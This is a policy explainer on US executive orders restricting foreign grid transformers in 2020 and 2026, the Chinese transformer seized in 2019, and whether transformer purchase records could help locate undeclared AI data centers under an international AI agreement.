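# Could Government Scrutiny of Grid Transformers Be Extended to Track Who Buys Power Equipment for AI?

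## Why would a government watch who supplies and who buys large transformers?

A transformer raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current. Every electric grid depends on transformers, because power is cheap to send over long distances only at high voltage, and almost nothing that runs on electricity can use it at that voltage. Since 2020 the United States government has treated the largest transformers as a security problem, and it has issued executive orders, the latest in August 2026, against equipment from countries it distrusts. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) need the same machines, and a big site needs many of them. Could the records used to screen foreign suppliers also show who is buying power equipment for AI?

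### What a transformer does

A transformer has two coils of wire wound around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil makes a magnetic field that keeps reversing, and the changing field induces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns of wire, so if the first coil has ten times as many turns as the second, 345,000 volts going in comes out as 34,500. Almost all the power gets through, and since power is voltage times current, a tenfold drop in voltage means a tenfold rise in current.

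Grids use transformers because raising the voltage lowers the current needed to carry the same power. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the loss to a hundredth. Grid operators therefore step the voltage up at the power plant and down again near the customer.

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead of megawatts (MW) because all the current in the coils heats them, including the part that does no useful work. The power factor is the ratio of useful power, in MW, to total power, in MVA. It is usually close to 1 in a data center, so the two figures are nearly the same.

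### From the transmission line to the racks

Smaller AI data centers connect to the local distribution network, and larger ones connect directly to transmission lines, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Pilz and Heim explain in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that the largest data centers each have a dedicated substation.

In a typical layout, the transmission line ends at that substation, where a handful of large power transformers lower the voltage to a medium level, often 34,500 volts or less. Switchgear (heavy-duty switches and breakers) splits the supply, and cables carry it to much smaller transformers beside each building, which lower the voltage again to a few hundred volts. Indoors, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that carries the load briefly if the grid fails, and then through distribution units to the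 computer racks. A site therefore buys a few very large transformers and hundreds of small ones.

Small transformers are close to a catalog product, but a large power transformer is ordered for one spot on the grid, with specific voltages, electrical impedance and limits on size and weight, and a unit designed for one substation may not fit another. In *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*, Jereza (2026), head of the Energy Department's Office of Electricity, blames "excessive customization", thin domestic capacity and dependence on imports for lead times of two years or more on critical equipment. Some transformers now cost four to nine times what they did five years ago. Imports make up around 80% of the US supply of power transformers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions*.

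### Two fears about foreign suppliers

A government might worry that a foreign maker has hidden something in a transformer's electronics, such as the controls that adjust voltage under load or run the cooling fans, or the sensors that report to a control room. The coils, oil and steel can't be hacked, but someone who could reach the electronics from outside might be able to damage the transformer or switch it off. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists tampering with power and cooling systems before installation among the threats to AI data centers. It singles out Chinese components as especially risky but adds that products made elsewhere may be susceptible too.

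The public evidence is fairly thin. In 2019 US authorities seized a Chinese transformer on its way to a Colorado substation, and the reasons remain classified, according to Popular Information's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies, warned that China's lead in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*. That warning is about exposure, which can exist without anyone having planted anything. The security firm Gladstone AI went further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on interviews with more than 100 specialists. According to Popular Information, the report stated that back-door electronics "are known to have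 been installed in Chinese-made transformers". Gladstone redacted parts of the public version, though, and outsiders can do little with the claim beyond noting its source.

The other fear is that a foreign supplier could hurt a country that buys most of its large transformers abroad by shipping late, even without tampering with them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Gladstone's prediction that lead times on Chinese generators and transformers will "start to lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts parts to its own projects. Such delays would also make an attack more damaging. Gladstone describes one costing as little as $20,000 that could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year, and it expects China to hold back the parts needed for the repair. The details of that attack are redacted, but the slow replacement, at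 least, fits what the Energy Department says about lead times.

Both fears are about who makes the transformer. A back door is as unwelcome in a transformer that feeds a hospital as in one that feeds a data center, so neither fear gives officials much reason to record what a transformer will power.

### Purchases as a way to find AI sites

The idea of watching buyers has a separate origin in research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. If governments agreed to cap the largest training runs, someone would have to look for undeclared data centers. Chips are the obvious thing to track, but some can't be traced to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which analysts had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too,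 but something like a million would still be unaccounted for, so it would help to track transformer purchases as well.

Satellite images offer one way to identify AI data centers. The research group Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI also acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave its user unknown, because rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats images as one layer of verification among several.

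Purchase records could reveal a planned data center earlier than images can, since images show a site only once construction begins. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1,000 MW. If a large transformer takes two years or more to arrive, then on the faster projects someone must have ordered it before the land was cleared, or found one that another buyer had given up. Commercial analysts already use equipment shipments this way. *Supply Chain Edge*, published by Panjiva, a firm that sells trade data, reports surging shipments of transformers, cooling systems and servers as a sign of AI construction.

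The idea goes back at least to 2023 as a proposal for governments. An appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists four ways to detect undeclared data centers. One, given a single bullet point, is to monitor the procurement of equipment "used for building and operating data centers". Baker says the appendix illustrates what could be done and is not a policy suggestion.

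Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, gave the idea its first fuller treatment. Three of their ten methods bear on it:

- Customs analysis would look for unexplained surges in imports of "critical hardware, equipment or raw materials". The model is Blue Lantern, a State Department program that checks where exported US arms end up.
- Financial intelligence would have banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering.
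- Energy monitoring would estimate a site's computing from the electricity it draws.

They also say how a cheater might get around each one by making chips domestically or using older ones, buying through shell companies, or putting the data center inside a power plant. The sketch is substantive and includes precedents and weaknesses, but nearly all the examples are about chips, and transformers never come up. That omission matters because some of the tricks work less well against transformer records. A data center hidden inside a power plant doesn't appear in the grid's consumption data, but it still needs transformers to bring the generators' output down to a voltage its racks can use.

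The 2025 proposals added more breadth than detail. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues in general terms that large-scale AI is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it requires so much physical equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation. They estimate that 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick) draw about 130 MW, and note that a naval reactor might supply that much covertly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closest to the transformer question with a two-sentence entry called "Information from data center suppliers", which correctly notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips.

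*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, shows how much the two approaches can differ. It would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, servers included, 16 H100s draw about as much power as a small restaurant might use, which is too little to identify from transformer sales records.

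Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals into tables, which have rows for chip registries, financial intelligence and power monitoring but none for purchases of electrical equipment. The customs idea seems to appear only as "detect illegal chip trade". The most developed study of suppliers other than chipmakers is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which examines who would have to help build a data center on the seabed. The list includes shipyards able to make submarine hulls, which exist in some 14 to 17 countries, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cable. With so few suppliers, watching them is practical. A land-based site draws on tens of thousands of ordinary building firms, and Teague and colleagues think cheating is more likely to involve a site on land disguised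 as an industrial facility. The number of large transformer makers probably falls somewhere in between, which is part of the reason to consider watching them.

Other researchers are refining the energy method. Training alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a meter for a whole facility could detect that pattern. Such a meter could show what a known site is doing, but it couldn't help find a site that hasn't switched on yet.

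The idea has been around for more than three years, but no one has turned it into a design. None of the three sources (Baker's bullet, the customs paragraph in Wasil and colleagues, and the two sentences on suppliers) specifies which equipment counts, above what size, or who would report it to whom. They also describe one country checking on another, whereas a US record of purchases by US companies would be a domestic tool, and a rival government would need a lot of persuading before relying on it.

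### How many transformers does a large site need?

A site that draws 1,000 MW at a power factor of 0.95 needs transformers that can carry 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053 MVA. In the substation, that means four units of 300 MVA or eleven of 100 MVA. If one of the four fails, the other three can carry only 900 MVA, so a careful owner buys one more of either size, for a total of five large units or twelve small ones. If the transformers inside the site are 2.5 to 3 MVA each, the same load takes about 350 to 420 of them.

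The total is realistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five US sites to reach about 1,000 MW each during 2026, including Meta's Prometheus and the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene draws 147 MW, so seven make about a gigawatt. Each building needs about 155 MVA of transformer capacity, or between 52 and 62 of the small units. The unit sizes of 300, 100 and 3 MVA are round numbers for illustration, because Epoch AI publishes the power of these sites but not the ratings of their transformers.

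The number of transformers also depends on what a company's announced megawatts cover. The 1,000 MW above is the site's total draw. If that figure were for the computers alone, adding cooling and other overheads would bring the total to between 1,200 and 1,400 MW under Epoch AI's default assumptions, and the substation would need five 300 MVA units, not counting any spare.

Transformer purchases quickly become less revealing as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, which four or five of the small transformers can handle. Even a large order doesn't prove that the buyer is building for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point to 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW, and a mine of that size would buy the same pair of 300 MVA units as an AI campus. A transformer's rating is also a poor guide to computing power, because chips keep getting more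 efficient. Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a transformer that takes two years to arrive will feed chips roughly two and a half times as efficient as those on sale when the buyer ordered it.

### What a useful record would contain

A rating and a delivery address are therefore not enough to connect a transformer to AI. An official would need a record of its end use, with seven fields.

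| Field | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Rating | Capacity in MVA, and the voltages on each side |
| Maker | The manufacturer and the country of the factory |
| Buyer | The company that signs the purchase order |
| Final user | The company whose computers will draw the power |
| Site | The location where the unit will run |
| Purpose | AI training, other computing, a factory, general grid supply |
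| Date of first power | The day the unit goes into service |

The buyer and final user need separate lines because they are often different companies. A utility or a developer may order the transformer, a cloud provider may run the building, and an AI company may rent the chips inside. The date of first power matters because a transformer can sit in a warehouse or go to a different project than its buyer intended.

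A government protecting the grid mainly needs to know who made a transformer, while one monitoring AI needs to know who will use it. A transformer from a trusted American factory raises no concern about its maker, but it could still go to a large undeclared AI site.

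## What did the 2020 order do, and why did it not last?

On May 1, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order (EO) 13920, "Securing the United States Bulk-Power System", which let the Energy Secretary block purchases of grid equipment from hostile countries. The Department of Energy (DOE) used it only once, to ban Chinese equipment in the substations that feed certain defense sites. President Biden suspended the ban four days after it took effect, and the order lapsed on May 1, 2021.

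### What the order covered

The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate transactions involving a foreign interest during a declared national emergency. Trump declared one over the unrestricted foreign supply of grid equipment. Such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and nobody renewed this one.

The prohibition applied to anyone under US jurisdiction who bought, imported, transferred or installed equipment for the bulk-power system, so it could cover private companies as well as utilities. It applied only if a foreign country or citizen had some interest in the equipment or in the contract to supply it. A transformer that an American-owned company built in Ohio and sold to a utility in Texas would normally have fallen outside the order, no matter who used the power.

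Even when a foreign interest was involved, a purchase became illegal only if the Energy Secretary, then Dan Brouillette, made two findings. The first was that someone tied to a "foreign adversary" had designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment. The second was that the deal posed an undue risk of sabotage to the grid or of catastrophe for infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

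A supplier's being subject to an adversary's jurisdiction was enough for the order to apply, so on its face it could cover a Western company's factory in China. Sobczak and Behr (2019) had reported in *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* that Siemens and ABB were among the largest foreign transformer makers to invest in Chinese factories. The Department of Energy's December 2020 questions and answers, *Executive Order on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, left similar questions about subsidiaries to a future rule.

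The order defined the bulk-power system as the facilities needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the generation that keeps it reliable. This included lines of 69 kilovolts (kV) and above but not local distribution. The equipment list included substation transformers, circuit breakers, turbines, backup generators, meters, protective relays and industrial control systems, but only for use in the system's substations, control rooms and power stations. A diesel generator beside a data hall would therefore probably have been outside the order. It is less clear whether the order covered a data center's own substation, because the definition doesn't settle whether the network needs a substation that serves one customer.

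The Secretary could approve a risky purchase on conditions, such as testing components or inspecting the factory. He could also set criteria for approving vendors or types of equipment in advance (prequalification) and publish a list of those that met them. Being on the list wouldn't have stopped him from blocking a later deal.

Trump also told DOE to identify risky equipment from adversary countries, including what was already on the grid, and to recommend ways to isolate, monitor or replace it. This would require an inventory, because nobody can isolate a transformer without knowing which substation it is in.

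### The transformer that went to New Mexico

On May 27, 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that federal officials had seized a large Chinese transformer at the port of Houston the previous summer. They had sent it to Sandia National Laboratories, a DOE lab that works on national security threats, according to Transformer Technology's *U.S. seized a power transformer shipped from China* (2020). This was the Colorado-bound transformer mentioned earlier, and its seizure is the only publicly known case of the US government taking a transformer to examine it.

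Public contract records show part of what happened. The buyer was the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a branch of DOE that runs transmission lines and sells power in the western states. WAPA ordered the transformer from Jiangsu Huapeng Transformer (JSHP) on September 26, 2017, for its Ault substation, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. The price was nearly $3 million. On September 25, 2019, WAPA awarded a $6.1 million contract without competition to a Texas firm for a transformer for Ault and equipment for two other sites. The records list Croatia as the place of work. WAPA was evidently seeking a replacement for the JSHP transformer.

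Jim Cai, JSHP's North American representative, told Vice that the company shipped the transformer from Shanghai in August 2019, and that before the ship docked, WAPA told JSHP to cancel its plans to deliver and install it. WAPA didn't want the warranty either, which is very unusual for a machine of this price. Cai told Behr and Vasquez (2020), in *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*, that WAPA did pay in full.

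The accounts of the trip to Sandia and the reasons for it came from unnamed sources. Those who spoke to Behr and Vasquez said that DOE headquarters wanted the equipment tested and that someone did test it. They also objected to the word "seizure", since WAPA belongs to DOE and the department was moving its own property. The Journal's report identified the suspected part as a monitor that detects deterioration in the transformer's insulating oil. The monitor is electronic, so the suspicion is at least plausible. But Cai said that JSHP had used electronic accessories from American and British makers, on WAPA's instructions. If so, someone would have had to tamper with those parts or add another to create a back door.

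Cai denied that there was any back door and said that none of the more than 7,000 large units his company had delivered worldwide had had a cybersecurity incident. *Chinese transformer provider clarifies foreign media report* (2020), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes an unnamed JSHP employee as saying that nobody had commandeered the company's transformer, because JSHP had already handed it over to the client. This is compatible with the American reports, since WAPA could send the transformer to a laboratory once it owned it, and JSHP had no way to know what the laboratory found.

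DOE has published no test result. In July 2020, Robert M. Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, and colleagues at the SANS Institute, a training organization, examined a claim that the discovery of a back door had prompted the executive order. According to Vice, they gave the claim a credibility score of zero because the person making it had offered no evidence and was in no position to know.

A year later, Latham Saddler, former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, said in an interview that testers had found hardware that "had the ability for somebody in China to switch it off". *Complaint and Petition* (Mabee, 2021), a private citizen's filing that asked federal regulators to require checks on Chinese equipment, quotes him. Saddler's former job makes his statement more credible than the rumor that Lee dismissed, but it is one sentence from an interview, with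 no laboratory report, photograph or named component to support it.

The secrecy led to some odd theories. Cai wondered whether DOE blamed a JSHP transformer in New Jersey for the electrical fault that turned the New York sky blue in December 2018. Engineers told Vice that this was close to impossible. WAPA's chief executive said only that the information was protected. In June 2021 David Jonas Bardin, a lawyer who had served under the first two Energy Secretaries, asked DOE to state in general terms whether Sandia had confirmed the reasons for the seizure. *Follow Up Comments of David Jonas Bardin* (2021) also described a large Chinese transformer as already running at Ault, which is hard to reconcile with the Croatian contract.

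Outsiders could reconstruct this much only because the buyer was a federal agency that had to publish its solicitations and contracts. A private data-center developer buying the same machine would not have left these public records.

### What DOE asked in July 2020

The order gave the Department of Energy (DOE) 150 days, until September 28, 2020, to publish rules. DOE began on July 8 with a request for information, *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (2020), which named the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as foreign adversaries. DOE also narrowed the equipment under discussion, seeking comments only on transformers rated at 20 MVA or more with a low-side voltage of at least 69 kV.

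The low side is the lower of a transformer's two voltages, and requiring at least 69 kV there excludes most transformers that feed a customer. A unit that lowers 345 kV to 138 kV to connect two parts of the transmission network meets the test. One that lowers 345 kV to 34.5 kV for the cables inside a data center doesn't, regardless of its size. The 300 MVA units in the earlier example of a 1,000 MW site are fifteen times DOE's minimum size and would still have been excluded. An AI campus would have had transformers that met DOE's criteria only if it lowered its voltage in two stages, with the first ending at 69 kV or more.

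The threshold looks like an engineering judgment about which equipment holds the network together, made without data centers in mind. It was also a little careless. DOE said it was interested in generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage at a power plant, but generators produce power at well under 69 kV, so a literal reading would have excluded those transformers as well.

DOE asked eight questions about supply chains and four about costs. It wanted to know, among other things:

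- whether utilities and vendors checked for foreign ownership, control or influence, including among their suppliers' suppliers
- whether they could produce a "bill of materials" listing the parts in their hardware, software and firmware
- how they tested equipment for weaknesses and who had access to it during installation
- what it would cost them to comply with the order

None of the questions concerned who would use the electricity. DOE came closest when it said it might write prequalification criteria first for equipment serving defense sites and "other critical loads".

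The comment period closed on August 24, and the September deadline passed without a rule. In December the Department of Energy was still reviewing the comments and had no criteria to announce for prequalified vendors.

### The ban of December 2020

On December 17, 2020, DOE issued its "Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities", to take effect on January 16, 2021. According to Mayer Brown's *Another One Bites the Dust* (2021), it was the only regulation or order DOE issued under EO 13920. The order covered only one of the six adversaries, China, which DOE believed was equipped and actively planning to undermine the US grid.

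The ban applied to what DOE called "responsible utilities", which owned or operated the electrical infrastructure serving a site that the Energy Secretary had designated a critical defense facility under the Federal Power Act. DOE said it would notify each utility within five business days, but refused on national security grounds to publish their names or say how many there were.

At each facility the ban covered a short stretch of grid. It began where the facility connected to its supply, at 69 kV or more, and ended with the next transmission substation upstream. For use on that stretch, a utility could not acquire, import, transfer or install any of the following if the maker or supplier was under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction:

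- power transformers with a low side of 69 kV or more, along with their controls, such as cooling systems and the tap changers that adjust voltage
- generator step-up transformers with a high side of 69 kV or more, along with the same kinds of controls
- circuit breakers operating at 69 kV or more
- reactors and capacitors, which keep voltage steady, at 69 kV or more
- software and firmware for any of these

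DOE corrected the error in its July request by using the high-side voltage of generator transformers. Neither the executive order nor the ban applied to transactions from before May 1, 2020, so utilities could keep the equipment they already had.

DOE also required two certifications. By February 15, 2021, each utility had to certify that it had given the defense facility priority in its plans for cutting power during a shortage and restoring it afterward. By March 17, it had to certify that it had made no prohibited transactions and had set up an internal process to track compliance. DOE dropped both deadlines before they arrived, so it received neither certification.

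### Suspended, then lapsed

On January 20, 2021, his first day in office, Biden signed EO 13990, a broad order on climate and environmental policy. In it, he suspended EO 13920 for 90 days and directed the Energy Secretary and the White House budget director to consider whether to recommend a replacement. The prohibition order had no other legal basis, so DOE treated it as suspended too and told utilities that it didn't expect them to submit certifications. DOE said it still expected utilities not to install the listed Chinese equipment in the meantime, but this was a request.

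Martin (2021) wrote in *Trump bulk-power order stalled* that by February nobody expected either order to return in its existing form. The new Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, revoked the prohibition order effective April 20, the day the suspension ended. DOE announced a new request for information the same day. The emergency expired on May 1.

Accounts differ on whether the 2020 executive order, EO 13920, was revoked or lapsed, and the official documents support "lapsed". In a notice updated on April 14, the Department of Energy (2021) said that Biden's order "does not rescind or revoke but instead suspends" the earlier one. The Department of Energy's *Securing Critical Electric Infrastructure* (2021), a web page from that June, describes the emergency as having "expired". Granholm revoked the December ban, not the order. On a strict reading, EO 13920 was back in force from April 20 to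 May 1, with no rule or ban under it.

The confusion is understandable because Biden's order revoked many of Trump's other orders on energy and climate, as Power Magazine noted while the 2020 order was still "in limbo". The legal difference is also small, since without a declared emergency DOE could no longer use IEEPA to ban anything under the 2020 order.

### What the industry and the government said

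Utilities generally didn't object to the order's aim. Tom Fanning, chief executive of the utility Southern Company, called the order "fantastic". But the government hadn't consulted the committee he co-chaired, through which utility executives and federal officials share warnings, before Trump signed the order. Another co-chair, Duane Highley, told Behr and Vasquez that there had been "a big rush" and that nobody was quite sure of the motive. Some industry officials said the government hadn't warned major utilities about the JSHP transformer either, even though they had been asking for intelligence on suppliers for years. Highley recalled that officials answered one such request by telling utilities to "Google it".

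The practical complaint was uncertainty. The ban formally began on May 1, 2020, but DOE hadn't identified any banned equipment, and transformer buyers have to commit to orders long before delivery. Allan Marks, a lawyer at Milbank, predicted delays and possibly higher costs while companies waited for the rules. Dealmakers also wanted to know whether the order affected projects connected to distribution lines. DOE had declined to draw a clear line, so the answer in August was "probably not", according to Martin (2020) in *DOE starts implementing Trump bulk-power system order*. Many developers' contracts required vendors to promise that no equipment would violate the order and to make reasonable efforts to get onto any approved list, according to Project Finance NewsWire's *Trump grid order update*.

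The order also partly duplicated a standard that required grid companies to manage supply-chain risks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability standards, had drafted it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had already approved it. The standard was due to take effect that October, but Trump's order didn't mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *E.O. 13920 and Bulk-Power System Supply Chain Security* (2020) warned of two processes with "potentially divergent goals", and of extra costs and delays if utilities had to wait for DOE to test and approve vendors.

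The Department of Energy (DOE) under Granholm gave a narrower reason for dropping the ban. In its *Revocation of Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities* (2021), DOE said it wanted "a stable policy environment" before the emergency expired, and time to develop a stronger, "administrable" strategy. The word "administrable" suggests that officials shared some of the industry's doubts about whether the old approach could work. DOE's reasoning explains why it ended the ban eleven days early, but not why Biden let the emergency expire when he could have renewed it.

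On its June page, DOE still called the growing use of Chinese equipment "a significant threat" and asked utilities to minimize the risk of installing it. The page also included the question of why DOE wouldn't keep the ban if the threat was so severe. In its answer, DOE again cited a stable policy environment and pointed to other programs.

The April 2021 request for information was supposed to lead to a replacement order. DOE asked for advice on a long-term strategy and on how far a future ban should reach. By the June 7 deadline, it had heard from many respondents, including utilities such as Duke Energy, Microsoft, and representatives of the Chinese equipment makers TBEA and Sungrow. A replacement, EO 14421, came only in August 2026. In the meantime, DOE turned to broader studies, including *Electric Grid Supply Chain Deep Dive Assessment* (Nguyen, Severson and colleagues, 2022).

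The order had no clear effect on trade. Mabee counted 66 transformers above 10 MVA arriving from China in 2020, up from 34 in 2019 and the most in any year since at least 2001. Buyers had probably ordered most of them before Trump signed the order, so the figure is weak evidence of how it affected new purchases. In August 2021, though, three months after the emergency ended, JSHP announced that an American company had ordered a 610 MVA transformer from it.

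### What anyone had to report

EO 13920 never produced a register of grid equipment. Answers to both requests for information were voluntary, and most of the July 2020 questions were about company practices, so a utility could answer them fully without naming a single transformer. The promises developers extracted from vendors stayed in private contracts. The certifications would have been compulsory, but DOE would have received only a statement that a company had bought nothing forbidden, without a list of what it had bought.

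The duty to identify equipment already installed could have led to an inventory, but no public one appeared. In July 2020, NERC issued an alert asking utilities about foreign equipment. Yet in June 2021, Bardin was still asking whether DOE would need to find out where the country's hundreds of large Chinese transformers were.

DOE did have the power to find out. IEEPA allows a president to demand records of the transactions it covers, under oath if necessary, and Trump had delegated his IEEPA powers to the Energy Secretary for this order. DOE never used this power to demand purchase records. A demand could have covered the buyer, site and purpose of each foreign transformer, but not purchases in which no foreigner had an interest.

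None of the questions or certifications covered the final use of the electricity. The December ban depended on final use in one respect, because it applied to a transformer only if the transformer helped power a designated defense facility. But the Energy Secretary had designated those facilities, so DOE already knew them and worked back from each one to the equipment upstream. To find an undeclared AI site, officials would have to start with a transformer and trace it to an unknown user, and nothing utilities had to file in 2020 or 2021 would have helped them do that.

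## What does the 2026 order cover, and does it reach data centers?

President Trump's second order on grid equipment, EO 14421 of August 26, 2026, lets the Energy Secretary block certain foreign purchases, much as the 2020 order did. It also covers batteries, inverters and software, and gives him power over equipment that is already running. Unlike the first order, it mentions data centers and AI, but only as a reason for protecting the grid. It probably covers a data center's main substation and little beyond it, though DOE has not yet set the boundary. Lawyers who wrote about the order in its first days called it EO 14420, because the government had not yet changed the number.

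### Why the order mentions AI

In *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump finds that the foreign threat has grown since his first term. AI, data centers, advanced manufacturing and defense production have made the country more dependent on electricity, so a successful attack or a break in the equipment supply would do more damage. He names two dangers, back doors and a cutoff of imports.

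This argument is about the consequences of an attack, in which the AI campus would be a customer that loses power. Officials therefore still have little reason to ask which company is renting the chips.

The order mentions AI and data centers only in its opening section, and the sections that give DOE its powers apply to grid equipment no matter who uses the electricity. Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, told Latitude Media that the wording seemed to target dependence on China "for AI-related infrastructure", and that may well have been the motive.

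### What the Energy Secretary can block

The order applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who buys, imports, transfers or installs "foreign-produced" equipment for the bulk-power system. As in 2020, a foreign country or citizen must have some interest in the deal, and the purchase becomes illegal only if the Energy Secretary makes two findings.

One required finding is that someone with ties to a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment. The 2026 order extends this to critical components, software, firmware, maintenance, digital services and remote access, so the finding could apply to a transformer from a trusted factory if a Chinese company services its monitoring system.

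The other finding concerns risk. Sabotage was already a ground for blocking a purchase in 2020, and the new order adds unauthorized access, malicious remote action and supply disruption. For transformers, supply disruption may be the most important addition, because it could let the Secretary block a machine with no suspicious electronics if he thinks relying on its maker would leave the grid short of equipment.

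*Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) notes that the order bars no purchase until DOE has found a risk. But the order took effect at once, and DOE can rule on a single purchase before it writes any general rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A developer who ordered a Chinese transformer in September 2026 broke no rule by doing so, though DOE could still stop the delivery or installation.

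The order covers only transactions "initiated" after August 26, but it doesn't define "initiated." McGuireWoods' *Executive Order Expands Scrutiny of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) lists deliveries and change orders under older supply agreements among the unclear cases. Because lead times are two years or more, the status of many transformers now on order could be unclear. A contract or permit from before the order doesn't by itself exempt a transaction.

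According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), the order also gives no indication of whether companies would get compensation, or extra time if the order makes them miss a federally controlled deadline. Some investors responded to the 2020 order by requiring developers to cover the cost of replacing any equipment the government might later reject, and Martin reports that many financing documents still contain such clauses.

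### Which suppliers count

The 2020 order targeted "foreign adversaries", of which DOE named six. The 2026 order uses a list from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern arms exports. Its term "Covered Foreign Entity" means any country under a US arms embargo or sanctions regime in those rules, or any person that such a country's government owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The Energy Secretary can add others if he finds their conduct harmful to US security or foreign policy.

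Martin counts 24 countries on the arms list, including all six from 2020 and unlikely sources of transformers such as Haiti and South Sudan. Boucher expects 99.9% of the affected imports, by value, to trace back to China.

As in 2020, the order covers a Western company's factory in China simply because it is under Chinese jurisdiction. It also appears to cover a Chinese company's factory in Mexico or South Korea, since the parent is a Covered Foreign Entity and the order reaches whatever such an entity owns. Boucher still treats coverage of these factories outside China as an open question, and other cases are harder, such as a minority Chinese stake or a transformer that a Turkish factory builds from a Chinese design. Bridget Bartol of NEMA, the trade association for electrical manufacturers, raised a similar difficulty about software, telling the trade publication Utility Dive that companies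 would want to know what it means for a covered entity to have designed and developed it.

### Equipment that is already running

The biggest change from 2020 is the power over installed equipment. Under the 2020 order, DOE only had to recommend what to do about it. Under the new order, the Secretary can set conditions on equipment from before August 26, 2026, and make its owner identify, monitor, secure, disconnect or remove it, once he has made the same two findings. Before ordering isolation, disconnection, replacement or removal, he must consider reliability and safety, whether secure replacements are available, and whether essential services would continue. He can also phase in the requirements.

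A separate clause lets him order "the replacement of equipment posing an unacceptable risk to national security". Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* (2026) notes that nothing in this clause limits it to grid equipment or to Covered Foreign Entities. A broad reading could cover a Chinese battery system inside a data hall. A court might reject that reading because the clause sits in a section about carrying out the rest of the order. IEEPA is another obstacle because it covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a company that paid for a machine years ago normally owns it outright. A continuing software license or maintenance contract might give a foreign supplier the required interest.

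Mass removal looks unlikely. Boucher expects DOE to target particular high-risk suppliers, because he thinks a ban on all Chinese batteries would remove 95% of the country's storage systems.

The order also requires DOE to identify risky equipment "as soon as practicable" and to recommend to the President ways to "identify, inventory, isolate, monitor, or replace" it. The word "inventory" is new in that list. Foley & Lardner call this an explicit inventory obligation, which slightly overstates the requirement, because DOE only has to recommend ways of making an inventory. The inventory would also cover only equipment that has ties to a Covered Foreign Entity and poses a risk. If an AI campus had one Chinese transformer and four Korean ones, even a perfect inventory would list only the Chinese one.

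### Licenses, approved lists and evasion

DOE can allow purchases that would otherwise be illegal. It may issue licenses or negotiate safeguards with the buyer as a condition of approval. As in 2020, it may also prequalify a vendor or type of equipment, which exempts later purchases from the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these procedures may matter as much to developers as the prohibitions do.

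Licensing and prequalification would also produce very different records. An official deciding on a license would presumably want to know who is buying the machine and where it will run. Prequalification is meant to avoid such questions, so the more vendors DOE approves in advance, the fewer purchases it would examine. Approval isn't permanent, though, and Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, lists how DOE will review and revoke approvals among the open issues.

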